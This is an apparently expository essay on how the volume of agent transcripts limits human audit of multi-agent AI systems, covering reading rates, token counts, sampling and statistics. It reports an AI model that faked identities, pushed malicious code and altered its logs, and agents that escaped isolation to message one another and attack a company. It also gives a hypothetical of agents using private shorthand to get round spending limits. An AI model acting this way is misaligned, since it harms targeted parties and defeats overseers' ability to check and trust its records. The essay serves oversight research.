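# Transcript volume in multi-agent AI systems and the limits of human audit

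## Agent transcripts and the claim that they explain the group

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share a task, usually by dividing it up and sending one another messages. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments towards a goal with limited human input. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that reads text and produces more of it, and the surrounding software stores the model's inputs and outputs. These records grow long because a single agent may take thousands of actions and produce millions of tokens of reasoning on one task. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and is roughly three quarters of an English word. Groups of agents produce even more text, and investigators of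 an incident in July 2026 had to reconstruct the conduct of about 1,200 agents.

Records of this size raise the practical question of how much of the text people can check and what they may conclude about the rest. They also bear on a dispute in the philosophy of social science, going back to Émile Durkheim and Max Weber, about whether facts about individuals suffice to explain what groups do. A complete record of everything each agent read, wrote and did may seem to leave nothing to say about the group as such, though this is less obvious when nobody can read the whole record.

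### What the records contain

Suppose a company asks an AI system to arrange a one-day workshop for forty people on a budget of €3,000. One agent, the orchestrator, receives the request and starts two sub-agents, which are further model instances that each do part of the task. The orchestrator assigns the venue to sub-agent A and the catering to sub-agent B, and allows each to spend up to €1,800. A pays €1,700 for a hall, and B pays €1,600 for lunch. The group has spent €3,300, which is €300 over budget, although neither sub-agent exceeded its own limit.

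The software stores three transcripts, one for each agent. A transcript is the sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs. B's transcript begins with its instructions, which include the task, the €1,800 limit and a list of available tools. The next entry is a chain of thought, which is text the model produces before its next step. Here it might compare two caterers. B then makes a tool call, a line of text in a fixed format that makes another program act, for instance by searching a price list or submitting a payment. The tool result is whatever that program sends back, such as a price or an error message. After some rounds of this, B writes a short report. The orchestrator's transcript has the same structure, and its chain of thought includes the reasoning behind the two limits, such as a prediction that neither part would cost the full €1,800.

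The message log records the messages that the agents sent to one another, with the sender, recipient and time of each. In the example, it holds two assignments and two reports. Most of this text also appears in the transcripts, as one agent's output and another's input, but the log puts the messages in order. It might show that B had already paid the caterer when A's report on the price of the hall reached the orchestrator.

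Practitioners use "transcript" and "trace" differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record of one attempt at a task, while OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a trace as the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. hamel.dev's *Q* (2025) defines a trace as every step across all agents and components in a session, and warns that vendors define the word differently. The narrower sense, with one transcript per agent, suits a question about individuals and groups because it keeps the members' records separate.

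A transcript can also accurately record what an agent wrote and still mislead readers about what happened. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Sub-agent A could likewise report a booking when the venue has only made a provisional one. A full record of the workshop would need to include the state of the venue's system as well as the agents' texts.

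A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that it uses to compute the probability of each possible next token, given the text so far. B's transcript records what B did, while the weights determine what it would probably have done in other circumstances, such as what it would have ordered under a limit of €1,500. Someone who has the weights can test this by restarting B from any point in its transcript with a line of the instructions changed. Because outputs vary from run to run, they have to repeat the test and count how often each outcome occurs. The weights alone do not show which of the many possible paths B took. If all three agents run on the same model, as they well might, they have identical weights and differ only in their inputs and the text they have produced since.

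### Methodological individualism

Methodological individualism is the view that social scientists should explain social events by the actions, attitudes and relations of individuals. Weber gave the doctrine its classic form in 1922. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, he accepted everyday talk of states or firms that plan and act, but held that sociology must treat them as "solely the resultants and modes of organization" of what particular persons do. He argued that only action can be understood from the inside, by knowing the motive for it, and that only individuals have motives.

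Karl Popper's former student J. W. N. Watkins made the demand stricter. His *Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1957) distinguishes two grades of explanation, in a passage quoted at length in Lukes's *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (1968). A "half-way" explanation accounts for one large-scale phenomenon by another, as when an economist explains inflation by full employment. We reach a "rock-bottom" explanation only when "we have deduced an account" of the phenomenon from statements about individuals' dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations to one another. Saying that the group coordinated badly would be a half-way explanation of the €300. A rock-bottom explanation would derive the two purchases from the orchestrator's prediction and the two limits, and the sum from those purchases.

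Watkins allowed an explanation to leave individuals anonymous and mention only typical dispositions. In an endnote, he rejected Ernest Gellner's charge that individualism would turn social scientists into mass producers of biographies. He also did not call half-way explanations false, which left room for objections. Lars Udehn, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, replied that being able to explain something through individuals does not create a duty to do so, least of all when the half-way account already serves the purpose at hand. The strictness is at least partly Watkins's own. Bulle (2025), in *What Is Methodological Individualism?*, argues that Watkins departed from the founding version of Carl Menger, Georg Simmel and Weber, which did not seek to reduce social knowledge to knowledge of individuals.

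Other philosophers disagree, holding that some groups are agents. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises the philosopher Christian List's criteria for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both, and a firm or a court may have all three. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List maintains that good social science often has to ascribe such states to groups, but grants that group agency has "individualistic" foundations.

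### The dispensability claim

Individualists and holists disagree largely about whether social science needs explanations that invoke social phenomena. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, individualists hold that it can and should do without them. Some individualists apply this only to final explanations, those that satisfy us in their own right, and tolerate talk of groups as a stopgap. The equivalent position about AI agents, which may be called the dispensability claim, is that complete records of the individual agents make explanation in terms of the group unnecessary.

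AI systems look like the best case for the claim. Lukes argued against the view that individuals are better known than institutions, partly on the ground that anyone can observe a court's procedure, while a criminal's motives are hidden. With AI agents, we can often read something close to a motive. Kirgis and colleagues observe that an agent's intent often appears in its chain of thought before any action reflects it. This should suit Weber's approach, which called for explanations in terms of reasons. Most of the items on Watkins's list are also on record. The weights hold the agents' dispositions, the instructions and payment records show their resources, and the message log shows the relations between them. The text each agent received and produced is a looser match for its beliefs, since a chain of thought need not mention everything in the computation that led to an action.

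The time and money required used to be another objection to explaining groups through their individual members. The entry on holism discusses Todd Jones's argument that group explanations are sometimes preferable because they take fewer resources to establish, and suggests that he meant the time and money needed to gather evidence about individuals. For a group of AI agents, the software gathers that evidence automatically, so the remaining expense is reading it. Investigators can even rerun an agent from the middle of its history, which historians cannot do with the people they study.

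### Determination, derivability and possession

"The records explain what the group did" can mean at least three things, and they differ in strength.

The weakest claim is determination, which holds that the facts about the individuals fix what the group did. Two situations alike in every individual fact could not differ in the group's conduct. Philosophers say that social facts supervene on individual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club unless some of its members change their beliefs or their relations to one another. In the workshop case, the total cannot differ from €3,300 unless A or B pays a different amount. The facts must include the budget in the orchestrator's instructions, because €3,300 is an overspend only relative to that budget. Determination settles little between individualists and holists,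 because most present-day holists accept it, though some add that material objects also help to fix the social facts. A blog post, Understanding Society's *Methodological individualism today* (2012), likewise finds that, of the theses called individualist, only those about what makes up social things are unequivocally plausible.

Derivability is the further claim that someone could work out what the group did from the individual facts. Understanding Society uses "strong emergentism" for the contrary view that some social properties do not follow, even in principle, from full knowledge of the individuals. According to Lukes, individualists usually have in mind a derivation that deduces the event from general laws and a statement of the initial conditions. For AI agents, the weights correspond roughly to the laws, and the transcripts supply the conditions. The overspend can be derived without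 laws, by adding up the individual amounts.

Facts about individual agents can determine a fact about the group even when a reader can't derive it, and this can happen with a very short record. Suppose A and B exchange a few messages before they pay, in a shorthand of their own that also fills their chains of thought, and agree to split one large bill so that each payment stays under its limit. How the messages affect each agent depends on its weights, so facts about the two agents determine whether they agreed. A reader who has only the transcripts has every character but may be unable to tell an agreement from noise. With the weights as well, the reader could alter the strings one at a time and rerun the agents, which might or might not yield a meaning that a person can state. Derivability therefore depends on what the "someone" has to work with. A defender can maintain that the agreement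 is derivable by granting this reader the weights, unlimited time and methods not yet invented, but the more the defender grants, the less the claim has to do with what an actual investigator could do.

Possession, the strongest of the three, requires that someone has worked out what the group did from the individual facts. Suppose the agents write plain English again, but the three transcripts sit unopened on a server. The company sees €3,300 on its card statement and knows that the group overspent. Anyone with access could work out how it happened in ten minutes, so derivability holds, but nobody has looked, so possession fails. Taken literally, Watkins's wording, "until we have deduced", requires possession. That reading may put too much weight on the tense, since he was setting a standard for finished explanations and was not considering large stores of unread evidence.

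Possession of an answer implies derivability, because anyone who has worked it out from the individual facts has shown that it can be done. Derivability implies determination, because the answer can be worked out only if those facts fix it. Neither implication holds in reverse. With three transcripts, working out the answer takes ten minutes, so it is easy to overlook the difference between an answer someone could derive and one someone has derived. People can then shift from using "it is all in the logs" to mean "someone could find out" to using it to mean "we know" without anyone noticing.

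### Length, gaps and tampering

Records can fail readers for reasons other than length, such as missing parts, and arguments about unreadable records go wrong when they confuse these problems. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's context is spread over the benchmark (the set of test tasks), the scaffold (the tools and prompts around the model) and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. If the orchestrator's instructions were missing from the workshop file, a reader could not recover the budget from the other pages, however carefully they read them. What counts as missing depends on the question. The log of an agent's steps may be enough to show what it is able to do, but an investigator judging whether it cheated on a task also needs the full instructions and constraints.

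A record may also be false. Fourie recounts a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model. During a cybersecurity test, the model created fake identities, tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Some trace of the original must have survived, because the Institute could report the alteration, but an agent that could rewrite the only copy of its log might leave no trace.

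Gaps and tampering damage the evidence, even for a reader with unlimited time. Fuller logging and storage that the agents cannot alter would address these problems. Length is a separate problem, and fuller logging makes it worse. The three interact in practice, since a gap is harder to notice in two million pages than in twenty, but the dispensability claim should be tested in the case most favourable to it, where the transcripts are complete and authentic. Suppose the company now runs two thousand sub-agents for a year of events, keeps every transcript intact, and again goes over budget. The individual facts determine the overspend as fully as they did with two sub-agents, and a reader with unlimited time could still derive it from them. But the length of the transcripts may prevent human readers from possessing the explanation. That risk depends on how much text such groups produce and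 how fast people can read it with understanding.

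## How much text the runs produce and how fast people can read it

Engineers at several companies have published token counts for groups of agents that worked for days or weeks. The counts range from millions to trillions. Some cover only generated tokens, which the models write as reasoning, tool calls, messages and reports. Others cover processed tokens, which include the text the models take in, most of it many times over. A run can process a hundred times as many tokens as it generates, and most of the processed tokens are repeated text that no reviewer would need to read.

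### Generated and processed tokens

A language model does not retain earlier steps, so the surrounding software resends the whole conversation each time the model has to act. Suppose the transcript of sub-agent B, which bought the lunch, grows by 1,000 tokens at every step, counting both what B writes and the results of its price-list lookups. After 100 steps the transcript holds 100,000 tokens. By then the model has processed 1,000 tokens of input at the second step, 2,000 at the third, and so on up to 99,000 at the last, for a total of 4.95 million.

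If each step adds *a* tokens, a run of *n* steps leaves a transcript of *na* tokens and makes the model process about *n*²*a*/2 tokens. Doubling the number of steps therefore doubles the transcript but quadruples the processing. Processing grows more slowly once the conversation fills the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The software then has to drop or summarise the older parts, which engineers call compaction.

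Providers store, or cache, the intermediate results for the unchanged part of a conversation to avoid recomputing them, so their bills list output tokens, uncached input tokens and cached input tokens separately. A reviewer needs to know the length of the distinct text, with each passage counted once, which none of these counts gives. It lies between the output count and the total input count. The output count is a safe minimum because it excludes the instructions and tool results, which are part of the transcript and which a reviewer may need. The total input count is too high because it includes the same passage again for every step at which the model received it.

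### From one transcript to a company's fleet

One agent's transcript can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. A transcript of 300,000 tokens is about 225,000 words, the length of a long novel. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of open-ended tasks that yield millions and sometimes billions of tokens. It analyses one research run that generated almost 13 million, 89% of them in work by sub-agents.

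Large programming projects provide the best first-hand figures. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents processed 2 billion input tokens and generated 140 million. If a line of code is about ten tokens, the compiler is about one million tokens long, less than 1% of what the agents generated. The rest is reasoning, commands, discarded attempts and reports, so someone who read the whole compiler would still have read almost none of the record of how it was made.

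The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, was larger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate more than half a million lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. The agents generated 690 million tokens and processed 5.9 billion tokens of uncached input and 72 billion of cached input. They processed about 113 input tokens for every token they generated, compared with 14 for the compiler. The distinct text in Bun's transcripts probably lies between the 690 million generated tokens and about 6.6 billion, the sum of generated tokens and uncached input.

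The highest reported total, which is also the hardest to interpret, comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. He gives the volume as "trillions of tokens" without separating generated from processed text. Most of these must be processed tokens, because to generate even one trillion in a week, a thousand agents would each have to write about 1,650 tokens a second without a break, well above the usual speed of such models. At the compiler's ratio of input to output, one trillion total tokens would include about 65 billion generated ones, and at Bun's ratio about 9 billion.

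In the two projects with separate counts, the compiler team generated roughly 625,000 tokens per agent per day and the Bun agents roughly 980,000. The true average for Bun is probably higher, because 64 was the peak number of agents rather than the usual one.

This rate can be used to estimate how many tokens whole companies generate, since their figures usually count agents instead. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs and how well they oversee their agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they wrote as fast as the agents in the two coding projects, they generated between 19 and 29 billion tokens a day.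 They may well have written less, since an agent waiting for an experiment to finish writes nothing.

People read very little of this text. According to Mint, Anthropic's software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 cases to human reviewers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people examine at most about one in a million. That total is uncertain, because Anthropic also reported analysing just over a billion agent decisions in all of August, which would leave only a few decisions per transcript. Either most transcripts are very short or the counts cover different sets of agents.

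OpenAI's spending figures give a rough estimate of how much text its researchers' agents produce. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of model computation a day at public prices, and the user at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The compiler cost just under $20,000, or about $143 per million generated tokens, and the Bun port cost about $239 per million. At those rates, $600 buys between 2.5 and 4 million generated tokens a day, and $7,000 buys between 29 and 49 million. OpenAI's models and prices differ from Anthropic's, so only the order of magnitude is informative.

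### Why the volume grows

Longer runs are the simplest cause. Anthropic measured the turns in Claude Code, its programming agent, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's request and the agent's reply. In early October 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By January 2026, that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes. It rose steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so transcripts can get longer even when the model stays the same. Anthropic suggests the rise is partly because experienced users came to trust the tool with more work.

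Tool output adds text that no agent wrote. When an agent runs a set of tests, the output may be one line or several thousand, and all of it enters the transcript unless an engineer limits it. Carlini had his test software print a few lines at most and write the details to separate files, which the agents could search. This shortens the transcript, but a reviewer who wants to know why an agent changed its approach may also have to find and read those files.

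Running agents in parallel multiplies the text produced in a given time. Sixty-four agents can fill 64 transcripts in the time one agent takes to fill one. Pilditch and colleagues point out that new models also arrive more often, which leaves evaluators less time to study each one. They therefore have more pages to read per run and more runs to read per year.

Delegation creates more transcripts for the same piece of work. In the Bun port, one agent translated a file, at least two others looked for faults in the translation, and another applied their corrections, so one change left text from at least four agents. In Cursor's system, planning agents could start more planners for parts of the project. If ten planners each start ten more, and each of those hands out ten tasks, a thousand workers produce transcripts in addition to the planners.

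Messages between agents lengthen the transcript of every agent that receives them, so a 200-token notice that a thousand agents read adds 200,000 tokens. Coordination can also add text without advancing the work. Lin's team first had agents lock a shared file while claiming tasks in it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. When the team removed the locks but kept all agents equal, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes for long periods.

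The last cause is duplicated context. Carlini started each session in a fresh environment, and the agent had to spend time orienting itself because it knew nothing of earlier work, so he told the agents to keep extensive notes on the project and its progress. If these notes were 10,000 tokens long, a made-up but modest figure, 2,000 sessions would leave 20 million tokens of copies. A program can remove exact copies before anyone reads the transcripts. It cannot safely remove all near-copies, because the agents kept editing the notes and the version an agent read may explain its mistake.

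These causes multiply one another. If a company runs its agents twice as long, starts four times as many, and has a second agent write an equally long check of each one's work, the record becomes sixteen times as long.

### Audit bandwidth and coverage

Audit bandwidth is how much of a record reviewers can check in a given time to a stated standard of understanding. The standard matters because different questions require different kinds of reading. In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent deleted a database. Such an event is rare and easy to confirm once found. Judging whether an agent solved a problem honestly takes longer for the same number of pages, because the reviewer has to follow the agent's reasoning and compare it with the instructions.

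Coverage is the share of the record that reviewers have checked to that standard:

coverage = reading rate × reviewer hours / record length

The reading speed for ordinary prose is an optimistic starting point. In a 2019 review of reading-speed studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At 0.75 words per token, this is about 317 tokens a minute, or 19,000 an hour. One person would need about 680 hours to read 13 million tokens once, which is 17 working weeks of 40 hours.

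The same rate gives the following reading times for the projects with known output. These times assume a 2,000-hour working year and cover only generated text, not what the tools returned.

| Project | Source | Tokens generated | Input tokens processed | Time for one person to read the generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research run | Pilditch and colleagues | 13 million | not given | 680 hours |
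| C compiler | Carlini | 140 million | 2 billion | 3.7 years |
| Port of Bun to Rust | Sumner | 690 million | 78 billion | 18 years |

An investigation can involve far more text. The July 2026 incident left roughly 1,300 transcripts. If each contained 3 million tokens, the total would be 3.9 billion tokens, and one person would need about 205,000 hours, or about 100 years of work, to read them. The transcript length is an assumption, and the reading time is proportional to it. At 300,000 tokens each, the transcripts would take about ten years to read.

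The formula also gives an upper limit on how much of the Bun record one engineer could have read. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output by hand and changing their instructions when something went wrong. If he had done nothing but read for twelve hours a day on all 11 days, he could have covered about 2.5 million tokens, less than 0.4% of what the agents generated. His other grounds for confidence in the result were a test suite with more than a million individual checks, his examination of whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and his side-by-side comparison of much of the new code with the old.

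Suppose agents working continuously generate *G* tokens a week and their reviewers can check *B*. If *B* is smaller than *G*, long-run coverage cannot exceed *B*/*G*, and the unread part grows by *G* − *B* every week. The compiler team generated 70 million tokens a week. Ten people reading for 40 hours each would check 7.6 million, or 11%, leaving 62 million unread each week.

One reader per agent would not be enough either. A person can read about 152,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and the agents in the two coding projects each generated four to six times that much a day. Anthropic would need 120,000 to 190,000 people reading seven days a week to keep up with 30,000 such agents. By the estimate from costs, the median OpenAI researcher's agents write 16 to 28 times as much in a day as the researcher could read by doing nothing else.

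### Slower reading and failing attention

All these times are too short because much of an agent's transcript is code, which people read more slowly than prose when they are looking for mistakes. SmartBear, a company that sells software for code review, studied reviews at Cisco and advises programmers to cover no more than about 500 lines an hour. At ten tokens a line, that is 5,000 tokens an hour, about a quarter of the rate for prose. At this speed, one reviewer would take about a year to read the million lines of Rust in the finished port. If everything in the 1,300 transcripts required the same care, reading them would take 390 years of work instead of 100.

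Sumner's account of the problems after the port shows why code demands this care. He lists 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the port and then stopped working, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line ran an operation and checked its result. The operation always ran in Zig, but Rust removes that kind of check, including the operation inside it, from the version of the program that users receive. Two reviewing agents had examined every line before it was added. A person reading at 238 words a minute would have been unlikely to notice the problem, because the line looked right and the error came from a rule of the language.

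Reviewers can read some parts of a transcript faster than prose. They can pass over a thousand lines of successful test results in seconds, and a file path may take up a dozen tokens but be read at a glance. Skimming is a less thorough check, however, and a reviewer who skips test results because they look routine has assumed that nothing in them matters. The factor of four is probably too high for a transcript that is mostly plain reasoning, and more accurate for one full of code.

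Attention also declines over time. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more double steps. Reading varied text at one's own pace is less monotonous than watching a dial, so the decline may be smaller for transcripts. But serious events in agents' records can be very rare. Anthropic's online monitor, which checks actions before the agents carry them out, blocked about one decision in 47,000. A person checking one decision every ten seconds would see a blocked one about once every 130 hours, or sixteen working days.

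Reviewers find a smaller share of problems than their coverage suggests, because they miss some on the pages they read. If problems are spread evenly through a record, the share that reviewers can expect to find is coverage multiplied by the chance that a reader notices a problem on the page. With 11% coverage and a 70% chance of noticing, they would find about 8% of the problems. If a second person read the same pages, the chance that at least one of them notices a problem would rise to 91%, provided that the two miss things independently, but each page would take twice as many hours. With a fixed staff, this would halve coverage, and reviewers would find only about 5% of the problems, although they could be surer about the pages they had read.

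After reading an agent's log, reviewers still have to label what the agent did. For their study of how test scores mislead, Kirgis and colleagues first read hundreds of agent logs closely, then had to sort the anomalies into types and compare them with cases that other organisations had documented. Pilditch and colleagues stress that labelling requires experts in the subject of the task, who are scarce. A reviewer has to know statistics to judge whether an agent's statistical method was sound, so hiring more fast readers who lack that knowledge would not allow an audit to check more of these methods.

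### Dividing the reading among many people

A large organisation might hire more readers. At the speed for prose, about 5,100 people could read the 1,300 transcripts in one 40-hour week, each reading about a quarter of one transcript. Coverage would be complete by the formula, but perhaps nobody could explain what the group of agents did, because the events that explain it may be in different people's portions.

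The workshop is a small example of the problem. If one person reads A's transcript and another reads B's, each will correctly report that their agent stayed within its limit. Only someone who sees both payments and the budget, which is in the orchestrator's transcript, can detect the overspend.

If *N* readers receive equal portions of a record at random, the chance that two related passages go to the same person is about 1/*N*, and for three passages it is about 1/*N*². With 5,100 readers, even two passages will almost always go to different people. The 1,300 transcripts form about 844,000 possible pairs, and before the investigation nobody knows which pairs matter. Pilditch and colleagues argue that human attention is a bottleneck partly because reviewers must connect events at distant points in a transcript.

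If each of the 5,100 readers writes a 500-word summary for a coordinator, the coordinator still receives 2.5 million words and needs almost 180 hours to read them. Each summary also has to condense about 570,000 words. The reader of B's transcript has no particular reason to mention a lunch that cost less than B was allowed to pay. A detail may matter only because of something in another transcript, which the reader deciding whether to include it has not seen.

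Dividing the material by subject works better when the investigators already have a question. If the company knows that it went over budget, a search program can collect every payment record in seconds, one person can add up the amounts, and investigators can use the message log to put the relevant exchanges in order. But it can be hard to know what to search for, because agents may refer to the same thing by different names or cause a problem through steps that each look harmless. And if one reader discovers on the fourth day that a common phrase had a special meaning among the agents, the others will have to reread earlier pages.

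## What a sample of transcripts can and cannot show

When reviewers can read only a small part of a record, how they choose that part limits what they can conclude about the rest. An engineer who picks sixty transcripts because they look odd may prove that a fault exists, but she cannot estimate how common it is. To do that, she needs to draw the sixty at random, which also lets her calculate a margin of error. Even then, she will probably miss a fault that occurs in only five out of a thousand transcripts.

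### Four ways to choose transcripts

The least demanding method is a spot check, in which someone opens a few transcripts because they are at the top of a list or a colleague has mentioned them. It is a good way to learn what the material looks like. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn researchers against skipping this stage in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, but add that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence. Nobody knows what chance each transcript had of being opened, so the ones that were read can't be used to calculate estimates for the whole set.

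In a random sample, every transcript has a known chance of selection. Suppose the company with 2,000 sub-agents draws 100 of their transcripts at random and finds that four agents exceeded their spending limits. Its best estimate is that 4% of all the agents, or 80, did so. Random selection also keeps reviewers' unconscious biases, such as a preference for short transcripts, from affecting the sample.

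In a stratified sample, reviewers divide the record into groups and draw transcripts at random from each, often at different rates. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a larger share of any category that is rare but important. In their example, conversations about mental health crises make up 5% of a chatbot's logs but are critical to the assessment. Reviewers then have to weight the results by the size of each group. Say that 1,900 of the company's 2,000 agents finished normally and 100 ran out of their token allowance. Reviewers read 100 transcripts from the large group and find two overspends, which suggests 38 in that group. They read 50 from the small group and find 20, which suggests 40. The estimate for the whole company is therefore 78 overspends, or 3.9%. Without weighting, the 22 overspends in 150 transcripts would give a rate of almost 15%.

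A strategic sample consists of transcripts in which reviewers expect to find something. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that produced error messages or nearly reached their length limit, since these may point to faulty tools or a badly designed task. They also suggest checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. Another warning sign is an agent that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. To cover more transcripts, reviewers can read only the start and end of some, or five turns on either side of an event.

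Reviewers should choose a sampling method based on what they have to prove. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a safety review may need only a few confirmed incidents, and a strategic sample is the quickest way to find them. A claim that agents rarely do something requires a random or stratified sample. A strategic sample that turns up no incidents is reassuring only to the extent that the reviewers guessed correctly where incidents would be.

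### Searching a large archive by keyword

People can badly misjudge how much a targeted search has found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied an archive of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, needed to defend a large corporate lawsuit. An IBM program called STAIRS could find any word or combination of words in the text. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for as many revisions as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer confirmed in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

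To check this belief, Blair and Maron had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they believed to be rich in relevant documents. Sampling the whole archive would have been inefficient, because for most requests fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a sample of 500 would have contained fewer than ten. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that they were not ordinary search results. For the 40 requests they measured, Blair and Maron found that the searches had retrieved an average of 20% of the relevant documents. That figure is a maximum, because it leaves out any relevant documents elsewhere in the archive.

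The lawyers' mistake is understandable because, on average, 79% of the documents they received were relevant, and they never saw the ones the searches had missed. Blair and Maron also had the lawyers repeat five of the searches at the terminal. The average share of relevant documents found rose from about 11% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Blair and Maron blame the method, which requires the searcher to predict the exact words that the writers of useful documents chose.

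Dubois and colleagues met the same difficulty with agents. To find transcripts in which an agent had refused its task, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but they then read further and found clear refusals with no obvious keyword. A language model can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words, so it should miss fewer than STAIRS would have. Reviewers still cannot tell from the flagged transcripts how many refusals it missed, and Dubois and colleagues advise them to read a sample of the unflagged ones too.

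### How many clean transcripts are enough

Financial auditors have long had rules about how much they may leave unexamined. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets US standards for auditors of listed companies, defines audit sampling in *AS 2315* as applying a check to less than 100 percent of the items in an account or class of transactions to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. An older PCAOB standard distinguishes sampling risk, the uncertainty that comes from examining only some items, from nonsampling risk, which covers all other uncertainty, such as the chance that an auditor examines a false invoice and does not notice it. The older standard accepts some uncertainty when the cost and time of examining everything justify it, given the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. Otherwise, the auditor must examine all the data.

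For a random sample of transcripts, reviewers can calculate the sampling risk. Let *p* be the prevalence of a behaviour, the share of all transcripts in which it occurs. A transcript drawn at random lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, the probability that all *n* transcripts in a sample lack it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a prevalence of 1%, someone who reads 100 transcripts has a 37% chance of seeing no case at all.

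The same formula gives the sample size needed to rule out a given rate. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the required sample is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or 2,995 transcripts after rounding up. If all 2,995 are clean, the reviewers can rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher at 95% confidence, because with a rate that high, a sample this size would be clean at most one time in twenty.

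When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* clean transcripts the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. With 60 clean transcripts, a reviewer can rule out only rates above about 5%, and with 300, rates above about 1%. Anthropic's online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that rare, a reviewer would need to sample about 141,000 decisions.

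The size of the whole record hardly affects these numbers, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A random sample of 2,995 would be enough for the 50 to 100 million transcripts that Anthropic's agents may produce in a week. But at a rate just below 1 in 1,000, even 50 million transcripts a week would include almost 50,000 bad ones. If each transcript is 300,000 tokens long, one person reading at the speed for ordinary prose would also need nearly 24 working years to read the sample.

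The upper limit of 1 in 1,000 also depends on finding no cases in the sample. A single case among the 2,995 transcripts would raise it to about 1 in 630. If readers notice the behaviour only 70% of the time when it occurs, the effective prevalence falls from *p* to 0.7*p*, and they must read about 4,280 transcripts without finding a case to rule out the same rate.

A sample of transcripts can easily miss rare behaviour, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Agents at OpenAI that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had a language model search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, and found between three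 and six real examples. A random sample of 60 transcripts would have had a 75% chance of missing all of them if there were six, and an 87% chance if there were three. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the investigators would have had to sample about 510 transcripts if there were six, or 820 if there were three.

Earlier, when they had only about 285 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues often used random samples of 10 to 30. In one of these scans, they checked whether the agents understood that they were doing something unintended. They found strong evidence that agents often said so, which a small sample is enough to establish. They also saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of its task, but this negative result is much weaker. Finding no such agent in 30 transcripts would still allow for them in about a tenth of the 285, and finding none in 10 would allow for them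 in about a quarter.

### Transcripts with a common cause

The formula assumes that each transcript adds independent evidence, and whether it does depends on the question. If reviewers want to know how many of a particular set of 1,300 agents tried to alter their logs, a sample gives a sound estimate even if the agents copied one another, because the set is fixed and the sample is random. Usually, though, people also want to know what similar agents will do next week or in another company. For that purpose, transcripts that are alike because of a common cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

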